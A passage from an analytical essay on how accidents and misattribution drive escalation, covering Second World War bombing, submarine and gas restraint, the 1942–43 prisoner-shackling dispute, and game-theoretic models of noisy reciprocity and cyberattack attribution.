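The stray bombs probably affected the date and the target more than the general course of the air war. British aircraft had been bombing Germany since May, and the main remaining limit was on bombing capital cities. On 8 July Churchill had written that he saw no way to win without an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" on Germany by heavy bombers. Germany had its own reasons to attack London in September, including the hope of drawing the remaining British fighters into battle before an invasion.

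### Why some accidents led to escalation and others did not

Legro compared bombing with two other kinds of warfare, the first of which was submarine attacks on merchant and passenger ships. In 1936, Britain and Germany had both reaffirmed rules that barred a submarine from sinking such a ship without first providing for the safety of those on board. Hitler ordered his submarine crews to obey these rules because unrestricted attacks had helped bring the United States into the First World War.

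Germany broke the rule on the day Britain declared war, 3 September 1939. That evening the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people. The submarine's captain, Fritz-Julius Lemp, said he had mistaken the ship for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro says the ship was lit and was not zigzagging, and that the evening was clear and Lemp had come close enough to recognise a liner. Britain called the sinking intentional and took defensive measures, some of which strained the rules. German submarine officers then cited those measures as a reason to drop the rules altogether, and by October Germany was largely attacking British merchant ships without restriction.

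German leaders at first sincerely denied responsibility for sinking the *Athenia*. When U-30 returned to port on 27 September, it became clear that the submarine had sunk the ship, but Hitler ordered the navy to keep this secret even from other German officials. In October German propaganda accused Churchill of sinking the ship with a hidden bomb. Hoch sees a parallel with Freiburg, because in both cases Germany presented its own error as an enemy crime.

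In gas warfare, by contrast, both sides repeatedly declined to treat incidents as provocations. Polish troops defending a bridge in September 1939 used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German command correctly assumed that Polish leaders had not ordered it, and a senior general stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. At Anzio in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied store of gas weapons and a cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart that the release was accidental, and the German commander accepted this without being able to check it.

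British commanders were just as reluctant. When Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would retaliate for any German use of gas on the Eastern Front, his chiefs of staff were alarmed, partly because Britain could not verify a Soviet report. A false or mistaken report could have committed Britain to starting a gas war with Germany.

Legro attributes the difference to what he calls organisational culture, an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. A service that favours a weapon will treat an incident as proof that the enemy has broken the rules, while one that dislikes the weapon will accept that the incident was an accident, sometimes on little evidence.

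| Incident | Response | What the services wanted, according to Legro |
|---|---|---|
| German submarine sinks the *Athenia* | Britain calls it deliberate, and the rules soon collapse | German submarine officers wanted to attack trade |
| Polish troops use gas against Germans | Germany does not retaliate | The German army thought gas slowed its advances |
| Britain bombs Mönchengladbach | Germany does not retaliate immediately | The Luftwaffe put support for the army first |
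| Germany bombs London by mistake | Britain bombs Berlin | The RAF believed bombing could win the war |

The RAF's belief went back to the First World War. Hugh Trenchard, its long-serving chief, held that bombing did twenty times as much damage to morale as to property, and he was known for keeping officers who agreed with him. The Royal Navy cared about battleships and thought little of submarine attacks on trade. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* within easy range and surfaced to order her to stop, as the rules required. A German aircraft drove the submarine away and the liner escaped. She was serving as a troopship, so *Salmon* could legally have sunk her without warning.

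Legro tests his cultural theory against three others, which predict escalation from the confusion of battle, fear of a surprise attack, or a general military appetite for force. By his own scoring, his theory fits all seven of his cases and none of the others fits more than three. The sample is small, and one case involves a British submarine that accidentally sank another British submarine, which broke no limit between enemies.

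The strongest objection is that each service may have wanted whatever suited its country's strategic position. Germany could not match the British surface fleet, so submarines were its best weapon at sea. After France fell, Britain had few ways to strike Germany other than bombing. Hitler still hoped for peace with Britain in the early summer of 1940, which gave him a reason to overlook British raids. If these circumstances produced both what the services wanted and what the governments decided, culture adds little to the explanation.

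Legro has some good replies. The Royal Navy neglected submarine attacks on trade even though it had spent years expecting to fight Japan, an island country that depended on shipping. Ignoring reports of Japanese gas attacks in China made strategic sense for Britain in 1942, while India was vulnerable to gas, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when that danger had passed. In July 1940, when it had become clear that Britain would fight on, the Luftwaffe still did not turn to terror bombing.

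Culture explains the timing much less convincingly. The RAF had believed in strategic bombing for two decades, including the months when the cabinet kept it from bombing the Ruhr. Its beliefs did not change between 7 and 15 May, but the military situation changed completely. Most plausibly, defeat in France made Britain willing to escalate, and the RAF's plans and training determined how it did so.

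### The shackling of prisoners, 1942–43

Bombing never returned to its earlier limits during the war. Britain and Germany did back down in the dispute over shackled prisoners, but it took them more than a year.

After the raid on Dieppe on 19 August 1942, the Germans found a British order to tie prisoners' hands to stop them destroying documents. On 2 September Germany threatened to shackle the men it had captured there. The Nelson Evening Mail's *The Dieppe Raid* (1942) reported that the War Office denied that anyone had tied a German prisoner's hands and promised to cancel any such order. The promise satisfied Germany, according to Malpass (2016), a doctoral thesis on British attitudes to German prisoners. But in Legion Magazine's *The ties that bind*, Roland Gravel, a Canadian gunner captured at Dieppe, later recalled orders to tie prisoners' thumbs behind their backs.

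The dispute resumed when British commandos raided Sark, a German-occupied Channel Island, on the night of 3–4 October. The Germans found that the commandos had tied the hands of four engineers and shot them as they tried to escape. Germany renewed its threat to shackle the Dieppe prisoners, and on 8 October the British cabinet decided that if Germany did so, Britain would shackle an equal number of Germans. Germany manacled 1,376 men, and Britain retaliated despite a German threat to shackle three times as many if it did.

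Each government could claim that the other had started it. Germany regarded tying prisoners' hands on the battlefield as the first offence. The War Office replied that the Geneva Convention did not explicitly forbid this, and that tying a man up was kinder than shooting him. The convention did forbid reprisals against prisoners, so Britain saw Germany's response as the first real violation, but the same ban applied to Britain's counter-reprisal.

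Churchill had good reason to expect trouble. In 1915, when he was in charge of the navy, Britain put captured German submarine crews in separate detention. Germany responded by sending British prisoners from prominent families to ordinary prisons, and Britain had to back down. Churchill had since read a report on such episodes and concluded that reprisals were unwise against a German government far more ruthless than the one in 1915.

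Britain was also in a weak position because Germany held many more British and Commonwealth prisoners than the Allies held Germans. Most of the Dieppe prisoners were Canadian, so a British decision put Canadians at risk. Britain also needed Canada's help to carry it out, because Canada held more German prisoners than Britain did. *Allied Unshackling* (Bridley, 2014) describes the resulting tension between Britain, Canada and the United States.

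The British public mostly disliked the policy too. The Spectator magazine argued that Britain could not compete with Germany in brutality and should not try. A retired naval commander wrote to his local paper that shackling helpless prisoners was wrong, and proposed destroying a small German city instead. He evidently felt bound by the rules on prisoners even though he saw no objection to killing civilians from the air.

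In October Britain offered, through Switzerland, to unshackle its prisoners if Germany did the same. Germany did not reply, according to press reports in the IBCC Digital Archive's *British prisoners in chains* (1942). On 12 December, after Swiss mediation, the Allies unshackled their prisoners while Germany still held many Allied prisoners in manacles. *Men in Manacles* (Vance, 1995) credits Canada with persuading Britain to stop first, and Malpass reports that opinion at home and in the Dominions forced Churchill to yield.

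Germany officially continued shackling prisoners until late 1943, when British assurances about the treatment of captives gave it grounds to stop. By then some guards had stopped enforcing the order and just left the right number of manacles in each room, as the Prisoners of War Museum's *Prisoners bound as a result of the Dieppe Raid* describes. The ICRC's *The Shackling of Prisoners* quotes the historian Alfred de Zayas, who gives the Red Cross all the credit for ending the shackling. The Red Cross may well have helped, but that account leaves out the Swiss government, the Canadians and Britain's decision to stop without waiting for Germany.

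Two weeks after the Sark raid, Hitler ordered his forces to kill captured commandos even if they were in uniform, and this part of the escalation was never reversed. *Operation Basalt* (2020) traces this Commando Order to the raid and describes its deadly effects on British and American special forces for the rest of the war.

### Which mistakes ended restraint?

None of these breakdowns came from a government sincerely blaming the wrong enemy. The bombing of Freiburg comes closest, but the Luftwaffe's leaders knew the bombs were German before German radio blamed someone else. The lie deceived the public, and Germany did not act on it for months.

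Misreading the enemy's intent played a larger part in the submarine war. Britain correctly blamed a German submarine for sinking the *Athenia*, but it wrongly assumed that the attack was German policy, when Hitler had ordered submarines not to make such attacks. The mistake was not the only cause of the breakdown, because German submarine officers already wanted to be free of the rules. Britain may have made the same kind of mistake about the bombing of London in August 1940, but Churchill was so ready to bomb Berlin that knowing the truth probably would not have stopped him.

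The British wanted to escalate when they made their decision of 15 May, as did the British commanders who ended the trench truces with raids. The shackling crisis instead arose from a disagreement over whether the rules had been broken. Both governments knew broadly what had happened, and each then chose to retaliate.

Better information would therefore have helped in only some of these cases. A prompt German admission about the *Athenia* might have slowed the collapse of the submarine rules, much as the Allied commander's message at Anzio prevented a misunderstanding about gas. A similar message could not have prevented Britain from bombing the Ruhr in May 1940, because the British cabinet was not acting on a mistake about what Germany had done.

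## What does a single mistake do to two sides that reciprocate?

At Anzio, the Allied commander could tell his German counterpart that the gas release was an accident, and the German commander could choose to believe him. A player following tit for tat can neither explain an accident nor excuse one. The player retaliates whatever the reason for the harm, so one slip can start a feud between two players who both want peace.

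### The rounds after one error

Suppose A and B both play tit for tat with the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0). In round 2, B means to cooperate (C) but defects (D) by mistake.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| B's move | C | D (error) | C | D | C | D |
| A's payoff | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B's payoff | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

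In round 3, A retaliates for the slip, while B copies A's cooperation from round 2. In round 4, B retaliates for A's defection, while A copies B's cooperation from round 3. They keep taking turns defecting until one of them makes another error. A perception error starts the same feud. If A wrongly believes that B defected in round 2, A defects in round 3 and B retaliates in round 4.

The next error can end the feud or make it worse. If the player whose turn it is to retaliate cooperates by mistake, both have cooperated, and they keep cooperating until another error. Something similar may have helped in the trenches, where many retaliatory shots missed. But if the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by mistake, both have defected, and they keep defecting until another error returns them to taking turns.

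In the long run, the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible states: both cooperating, both defecting, only A defecting and only B defecting. A formula in *Direct Reciprocity* shows why. Take two players with the same strategy, who cooperate with probability x after the other has cooperated and with probability y after it has defected. Each of them will cooperate in a share y/(1 − x + y) of all rounds. If tit-for-tat players err with probability e, then x = 1 − e and y = e, and the share is e/2e, or one half. In the long run the two players' choices within a round are also independent of each other, so each of the four states takes up a quarter of the rounds. The average payoff is

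(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25,

compared with 3 for unbroken cooperation.

In the long run, players who err once in a thousand moves do as badly as players who err once in ten. Rarer errors only make each spell of peace or feuding last longer. If each player errs on 1% of moves, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, and the feud that follows also lasts about 50 rounds. The loss therefore matters most in long relationships. If two such players meet only ten times, the chance of any error is about 18%.

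This calculation assumes that errors are as likely to turn defection into cooperation as the reverse. Herrera and Kydd (2023), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, concentrate on errors that turn cooperation into defection, which they think are more common between states. In 1999, for example, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy during the Kosovo war and killed three people. The United States said the cause was an outdated map. It is hard to think of a case where a state meant to attack an embassy and cooperated by accident. If all errors turn cooperation into defection, none can end the feud. The second error leaves both players defecting for good, and they earn 1 point a round.

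### Forgiving some defections at random

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare three ways of dealing with such errors: making tit for tat more generous, making it contrite, and replacing it with a different strategy.

Generous tit for tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but it lets some defections pass at random. It has to forgive often enough to end feuds and seldom enough to deter attacks. The highest safe probability of forgiving, for a very patient rival, is

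g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

The two terms prevent different kinds of exploitation. As before, a single lapse gains 2 points and then loses 3 if the victim retaliates, which now happens with probability 1 − g. The lapse brings no net gain on average as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be no higher than 1/3. A rival who always defects gets 5 points whenever the victim forgives and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 4g. That exceeds the 3 points from steady cooperation if g is above 1/2. With these payoffs, the limit of 1/3 is the stricter one. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) accordingly describes a generous player who retaliates against only two thirds of defections.

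Each time a player is due to retaliate, it now has a one-in-three chance of cooperating instead. A feud lasts three rounds on average, counting the original mistake. Two generous players average about 2.97 points a round when 1% of moves are errors, and 2.74 even when 10% are.

However, forgiveness also weakens deterrence. A rival gains as much from a forgiven defection as from an unnoticed one, so a player who forgives one third of defections must catch and punish all the rest to deter the rival. Players must also forgive less often when their rivals are less patient. At a discount factor of 0.8, the safe level of forgiveness falls to one sixth, and the average feud lasts six rounds.

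A less forgiving player outscores a more generous one when the two meet. *Direct Reciprocity* analyzes a match between a generous player, who cooperates after 90% of the other's cooperative moves and 30% of its defections, and a suspicious one, who does so after 70% and 10%. The suspicious player averages 2.57 points and the generous one 1.94. But if the suspicious player had been equally generous, both would have averaged 2.69. Its suspicion put it ahead of its opponent but lowered its own score, so a player who cares more about its own score than about beating its rival has no reason to copy it.

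### Accepting punishment for one's own mistake

Players using contrite tit for tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, keep track of who is to blame. Both players start in good standing, and cooperating always keeps or restores it. A player who defects falls into bad standing, unless that player was in good standing and the other was not, in which case the defection counts as fair punishment. A player using the strategy defects only when the other player is in bad standing and it is not.

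If both sides are contrite and B defects by mistake, B accepts one round of punishment without retaliating, and both then return to cooperation. B gets 5 and then 0, while A gets 0 and then 5, so each ends up with only 1 point less than under steady cooperation. Contrition also makes the threat to retaliate more believable than it is under ordinary tit for tat, because the offender will not retaliate in turn and punishing is therefore in the victim's interest. Herrera and Kydd note that two contrite players are in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

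Contrite tit for tat did well in computer simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues, in which successful strategies spread and new ones appeared at random. They began 100 simulations with a population that always defected, with the temptation payoff raised to 5.5. In 79 of them, the population ended up playing contrite tit for tat or close variants of it. Players in the simulations sometimes made the wrong move, but they always saw correctly what the other had done.

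Contrition fails when the players disagree about what happened. Suppose B cooperates in round 2 but A thinks B defected. A punishes B in round 3, believing this to be fair. B knows it did nothing wrong, so it sees A's move as an unprovoked attack and punishes A in round 4. A expected B to accept the punishment, so it sees B's move as a second offence. Each player believes it is in good standing throughout, and the feud continues as it would under ordinary tit for tat. Britain and Germany reached a similar position over shackled prisoners, since neither government accepted that it had broken the rules first.

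### Changing course after a bad result

Under win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, a player repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0, regardless of who was to blame. The player therefore cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. The table compares this strategy with contrite tit for tat, giving A's actual move first and B's second.

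| Strategy and error in round 2 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite: B defects by mistake | C, D | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| Contrite: A misreads B's cooperation | C, C | D, C | C, D | D, C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift: B defects by mistake | C, D | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift: A misreads B's cooperation | C, C | D, C | D, D | C, C |

Win-stay, lose-shift repairs both errors because both players return to cooperation after a round of mutual defection, no matter who caused the trouble. But it is weak at deterring deliberate defection. A player who defects once against it gets 5 points and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation. Since the 5 points come first, anyone who discounts the future at all gains by defecting. A rival who always defects does better still, because win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation every other round.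 The rival averages 3 points per round, as much as it would get from mutual cooperation, and its victim averages half a point.

Win-stay, lose-shift can also exploit the other player. It corrects a mistake only when the mistake brings a bad result, so if it defects by accident against a player who always cooperates, it earns 5 points and keeps defecting.

Boerlijst and colleagues describe a more cautious version that returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It recovers from both kinds of error, and the longer punishment makes a deliberate defection unprofitable when the discount factor exceeds about 0.62. A permanent defector can still exploit it, but only every third round.

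Boyd and Mathew (2021) pointed out that nobody had shown generous tit for tat or win-stay, lose-shift to sustain cooperation when misreadings are frequent. Herrera and Kydd have since tested nine strategies in a tournament with both kinds of error. Exploiting the other side earned 6 points, mutual cooperation 5, mutual defection 2, and being exploited 1. When each kind of error occurred 10% of the time, two contrite players averaged only 2.17 points, while two players using a new strategy called Don't Look Back in Anger averaged 3.89. This strategy retaliates when exploited, but returns to cooperating after two rounds of mutual defection. It also returns to cooperating after each side has exploited the other for one round, which it treats as making them even. It became the most common strategy under most of the error rates they tried.

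The tournament is good evidence against insisting on an apology, but weaker evidence that Don't Look Back in Anger is better than generosity. The tournament's generous version of tit for tat forgave only 5% of defections, although the formula above would allow up to 75% with these payoffs. Don't Look Back in Anger also did poorly against a permanent defector, averaging 1.67 points to the defector's 3.18.

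### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Sometimes a player cannot see a rival's move and has to infer it from the results. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this problem for a cartel, a group of firms that agree to keep prices high by limiting output. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others are producing. A low price may mean that a rival is secretly selling more or that customers are buying less.

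In their model, the firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they return to ordinary competition for a fixed period, and then the cartel resumes. If the period is long enough, no firm wants to cheat, so only weak demand starts a price war, and the firms can work this out. They still have to fight the price war, because excusing low prices would make secret selling profitable.

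A simplified version with the payoffs used here shows how much this costs. Suppose a bad signal appears with probability a when both players cooperate and with a higher probability b when one of them defects. After a bad signal, both defect for a while, which costs each of them L points in total compared with continued cooperation. Defecting gains 2 points at once but raises the chance of punishment in the next round by b − a. To deter it, δ(b − a)L must be at least 2. Honest players still face the punishment with probability a, so each round of cooperation carries an expected cost of at least

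δaL = 2a/(b − a).

If the chance of a bad signal is 10% after cooperation (a) and 60% after defection (b), the players lose at least 0.4 points a round and can average at most 2.6 instead of 3. Only a clearer signal can raise this maximum. More patience can't, because δ has cancelled out. If defection only doubles the chance of a bad signal, from 10% to 20%, the loss rises to 2 points a round, and cooperation is worth no more than permanent defection.

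### How doubt about the past can end a conflict

The firms in Green and Porter's model all see the same price, so they start and stop punishing together. Rival states and ethnic groups often have no such shared evidence. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) build on their 2014 model to study what happens when one side misreads an act and the other is unaware of the misreading.

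In their game, each of two groups is either normal or hostile. A hostile group always attacks. A normal group prefers peace as long as the other side is peaceful, so it attacks only out of fear, and the game is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma. In each period one group acts and the other responds to what it thinks it has seen, and they swap roles in the next period. A peaceful act occasionally looks like an attack, but an attack never looks peaceful. Both groups think only about the current period. When a normal group acts first, it is peaceful only if it thinks the other side is unlikely enough to be hostile.

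Two normal groups eventually settle into peace if both can see when one has misread the other. The group that has been peaceful understands why the other is attacking and keeps offering peace until the other sees the offer correctly.

A misreading that only one side knows about can be much more damaging. Suppose A acts peacefully and B mistakes this for an attack. B attacks in the next period. A doesn't know about the mistake and takes B's attack as evidence that B is hostile, so A attacks in turn, which confirms B's fear. If both sides remember the whole history, a single early misreading can trap them in conflict permanently, even though both are normal.

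With short memories, the conflict ends. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suppose that each generation sees only the other side's latest act and does not know what led to it. Let μ be the initial probability that the other group is hostile and π the chance of misreading a peaceful act. Over n periods, the chance that at least one misreading has started a conflict between two normal groups is 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ. A generation that sees an attack in period n therefore puts the probability that the other group is hostile at

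μ / (μ + (1 − μ)(1 − (1 − π)ⁿ)).

If each group starts with a 10% suspicion that the other is hostile (μ) and has a 5% chance of misreading peace as an attack (π), seeing an attack in the first period raises its suspicion to 69%, because there has been only one opportunity for a mistake. Seeing an attack in the eighth period raises it to just under 25%, because a misreading in any of the eight periods could have started the fighting. If normal groups are willing to risk peace once their suspicion falls below 25%, the generation that sees an attack in period 8 will try peace in period 9. The attempt succeeds unless the other side misreads it, which starts the cycle again. Peace returns in this model because neither side can tell who started the conflict, whereas contrite tit for tat requires the players to agree on who did.

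Making misreadings rarer reduces conflict only slightly in this model. If the chance of a misreading, π, falls from 5% to 1% and the 25% threshold stays the same, conflicts start less often. But an attack becomes stronger evidence of hostility, so the groups wait 41 periods between attempts at peace instead of 8. The share of periods with fighting falls only from about 20% to about 18%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that mediators need to reduce mistrust as well as misreadings, or help each side recognise when the other has misunderstood it.

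The paper illustrates the model's cycles with Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought a series of civil wars from 1851 to 1902. After about four decades of relative peace, serious violence returned in the 1940s, and the parties agreed to share power in 1957. Hardliners such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez helped to arrange the agreement, which suggests that the two sides had not simply become more moderate. The example fits the model's pattern but does little to confirm its mechanism, since exhaustion or a change in the balance of power could also end a war. The model's assumption about memory is also extreme, because many groups pass down detailed accounts of who wronged whom. These groups are closer to the version of the model in which conflict becomes permanent.

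### What people do when they know that errors happen

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people handle execution errors. They had 384 volunteers at a Harvard laboratory play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing with the same partner, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main version, a computer reversed each player's intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's actual move, so they could not tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one.

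A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. When the partner gained only 3, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and players cooperated 32% of the time. When the partner gained more, cooperation could be an equilibrium, and players cooperated 49% to 61% of the time. The table shows how behaviour changed with the error rate when the partner gained 8 points.

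| Behaviour in the last four games | No errors | Errors in 1/16 of moves | Errors in 1/8 of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation overall | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Cooperation straight after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Return to cooperation after retaliating | 19% | 47% | 32% |

Players were much slower to retaliate when they knew that a defection might be an accident, and many said afterwards that this was their reason. Cooperation was as common at the lower error rate as it was without errors. When errors were twice as frequent, cooperation fell and more players defected from the start.

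Fudenberg and colleagues also estimated which strategies the players were using. In the version with the largest benefit and the most errors, only about 7% played tit for tat, while about 20% played tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Others defected permanently after two or three bad rounds. Most of this tolerance came from counting defections, not from forgiving at random as generous tit for tat does. Counting makes a player easier to exploit, since a rival who defects every other round never provokes tit for two tats. Nobody appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift, although it was an equilibrium with these payoffs. People may find its rule of cooperating after mutual defection odd.

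The basic result seems sound, since another team replicated it in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies. But tolerance was easier in the laboratory than it usually is between enemies. The players knew the exact error rate, stood to lose only a few dollars, and had a single partner, so they always knew who had harmed them. A government that underestimates how often accidents happen may behave more like the players in the version without errors, who retaliated after more than half of first defections.

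### Why matching an attack can escalate a conflict

In the prisoner's dilemma, every defection does the same harm, so a feud can last but can't become more severe. Real retaliation varies in strength, so a player who wants to retaliate equally has to judge how hard the other side struck. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues found that people misjudge this even when they are trying to be fair.

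In one experiment, six pairs of people took turns pressing on each other's fingers. Each person rested a left index finger under a small lever, and a motor began the exchange with a light press of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a 25-gram object. Each person was told to return exactly the force they had just felt, and neither knew what the other had been told. The force rose by an average of 38% on every turn, so after eight turns it had increased more than tenfold. The rise was significant in all six pairs. To keep the force steady, each person would have had to aim for only about 72% of the force they felt.

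Twelve other people took the test alone, to show where the extra force came from. A motor pressed on one finger, and they tried to reproduce the force by pressing on that finger with their other hand. They consistently pressed too hard. The brain predicts the effects of the body's own movements and dampens the resulting sensation, so a force feels weaker to the person producing it. Two children who each insist that the other hit harder may both be honestly reporting what they felt.

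Forgiving an occasional blow would not fully correct this error, because it pushes in the same direction every time, unlike the random errors in the earlier models, and both players believe they are returning exactly what they received. It is less certain how far the result extends beyond physical contact. When the twelve people controlled the motor with a joystick instead of pressing directly, they matched the original force much more accurately. The finding by Shergill and colleagues therefore explains escalation in a shoving match better than in a bombing campaign, where a commander judges the damage from reports and photographs. Commanders may still overestimate the harm they suffer or underestimate the harm they do, but for other reasons.

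## What happens when the victim cannot tell who attacked?

In the games so far, a victim always knew who had harmed it, because there was only one other player. With three players, it may not know. Suppose V, X and Z all play tit for tat and none has attacked yet. In round 1, Z attacks V and leaves traces that point to X.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Attacks V, disguised as X | Peaceful | Peaceful | Peaceful |
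| V towards X | Peaceful | Strikes X | Peaceful | Strikes X |
| X towards V | Peaceful | Peaceful | Strikes V | Peaceful |

V strikes X in round 2 and considers this fair retaliation. X has done nothing, so it sees an unprovoked attack and strikes back in round 3. V and X are now in the same feud that followed a single slip in the two-player game, and each earns an average of 2.5 points a round from the other instead of 3. Z goes unpunished and keeps whatever it gained.

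Contrition can't end this feud, just as it can't end one that starts with a misread move. Generosity can, but Z can start another feud at any time. If X could not tell who had struck it, the fighting would stop after V's first strike. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, suggest that misattribution might sometimes act as a "firewall" in this way, keeping a conflict from spreading.

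In the 1950s, American strategists feared that a country with few nuclear weapons, meaning China, could set off a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union and emerge the least damaged. They called this catalytic war, as Hayes recounts in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2018). Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* (1962) tabulates suspicion, retaliation and casualties for each country. The fear faded in the 1960s because either superpower could have devastated the instigator too. It returned after the Cold War, when more states had nuclear weapons, and Hayes also worries about terrorists, over whom nuclear states have the least control.

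### How sure must the victim be?

Suppose an attack on V could have come from X, Y or Z, and V initially thinks each equally likely. The evidence points to X. Evidence like this turns up with probability 0.8 if X did it and 0.1 if either of the others did. By Bayes' rule, V's confidence that X is guilty is

0.8/(0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.80.

Now suppose V learns that Z can forge X's traces and succeeds half the time. An attack by Z then produces evidence against X with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and V's confidence in X's guilt falls to

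0.8/(0.8 + 0.1 + 0.55) ≈ 0.55.

Whether V should retaliate depends on what it has to gain and lose. Let B be the gain from punishing the guilty party and L the loss from punishing an innocent one. If V's confidence is p, retaliation brings pB − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

p > L/(B + L).

If L is twice B, the threshold is 2/3. V should therefore retaliate when its confidence is 0.80 but not when it is 0.55. Z needs a success rate of only 22% to bring V's confidence down to the threshold, and AI tools that imitate other attackers could make that rate easier to reach.

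If V doesn't know about the forgeries, it will retaliate against X and be wrong about 45% of the time. If V does know, it will hold back even when the traces point to X, so skilled forgery also lets X attack V freely. Baliga and colleagues quote two writers on cybersecurity, Singer and Friedman, who describe how this happens with China. Hackers elsewhere have a reason to work through Chinese computers, which makes it easier for Chinese hackers to deny their own attacks.

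This kind of doubt seems to have affected American policy. In the early 2000s, hackers stole helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from American military networks in a series of intrusions called Titan Rain. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the culprits could have been private Chinese hackers or another country posing as China. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) gives this uncertainty as the reason the United States did not retaliate.

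Doing nothing can also harm the victim, for example when the public is angry at a government that lets an attack pass. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas, Forrest and Axelrod, 2017) includes this harm in a game between an attacker and a victim. The victim in that game is unsure whether blame will hurt the attacker, but the same reasoning applies when the victim is unsure who is guilty. If the harm from doing nothing is D, the threshold falls to (L − D)/(B + L). With L still twice B, and D half of B, the threshold is 1/2. V will then retaliate at a confidence of 0.55, even though it knows about the forgeries and is nearly as likely to hit an innocent party as a guilty one.

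### How one aggressive attacker makes others bolder

The calculation so far takes the attackers' behaviour as given. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, attackers also respond to how the victim assigns blame. The model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to use it. The defender then receives a signal representing everything it can learn about the incident, such as the target, the location of the servers and the style of the code. The defender may miss an attack, see one that never happened or blame the wrong attacker. It then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

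The target of retaliation loses 1 point. An attacker gains x from an attack, and only the attacker knows x. The defender gains y from punishing the guilty and loses 1 − y from punishing the innocent, so the threshold L/(B + L) becomes 1 − y. An attacker goes ahead when x is larger than the amount by which attacking raises its risk of retaliation. Only the increase matters, because the defender might mistakenly retaliate against an agent that did nothing.

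In equilibrium, no attacker can do better by changing its behaviour, and the defender's suspicions reflect how often each attacker really attacks. The attackers affect one another through these suspicions. In the example with X, Y and Z, and leaving forgery aside, suppose X starts attacking four times as often as the others. Evidence pointing to Z used to give V a confidence of 0.80 that Z was guilty. It now gives only

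0.8/(0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1) ≈ 0.62,

because X's many attacks sometimes leave evidence that points to Z. V no longer retaliates against Z, so Z can attack more often, and so can Y for the same reason. Their attacks then draw some suspicion away from X.

A defender therefore can't safely concentrate its retaliation on its most aggressive rivals. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky says that if the United States retaliated against Russia and China for every cyberattack, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

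This feedback is limited because the victim suspects each attacker relative to the others. If every attacker doubled its attacks, the victim would suspect each one, and retaliate against it, at least as much as before. The model therefore has only one equilibrium. Some models of crime have several, because a crime wave can overwhelm the police and so sustain itself.

Baliga and colleagues also conclude that, other things being equal, a forger should imitate a rival that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to detect and recognise. Evidence against such a rival is usually correct, so the defender is likely to believe it. This fits a case reported by the US National Security Agency, in which Russian hackers used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East.

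In the model, attackers use false flags to hide rather than to start a fight, because an attacker gains nothing when the defender punishes someone else. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have every reason to stage a hack that looked Chinese. Such a provocateur would need to hide its ability to forge evidence, since the plan works only if the victim believes the evidence. An attacker that only wants to avoid punishment benefits from forgery even when the victim knows it is possible.

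### How better evidence can lead to more attacks

Baliga and colleagues show that deterrence can weaken when the defender gets better at either detecting attacks or identifying attackers.

In their hypothetical example about detection, Israel and Saudi Arabia may attack Iran, which retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who did it. At first, Iran fails to detect a third of Israeli attacks, but one kind of evidence appears only after Saudi attacks. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they produce that same evidence. Iran can no longer rely on it to blame Saudi Arabia, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Since some Saudi attacks look Israeli, the increase in Saudi attacks also weakens the evidence against Israel. Iran ends up never retaliating, and both countries attack whenever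 they can.

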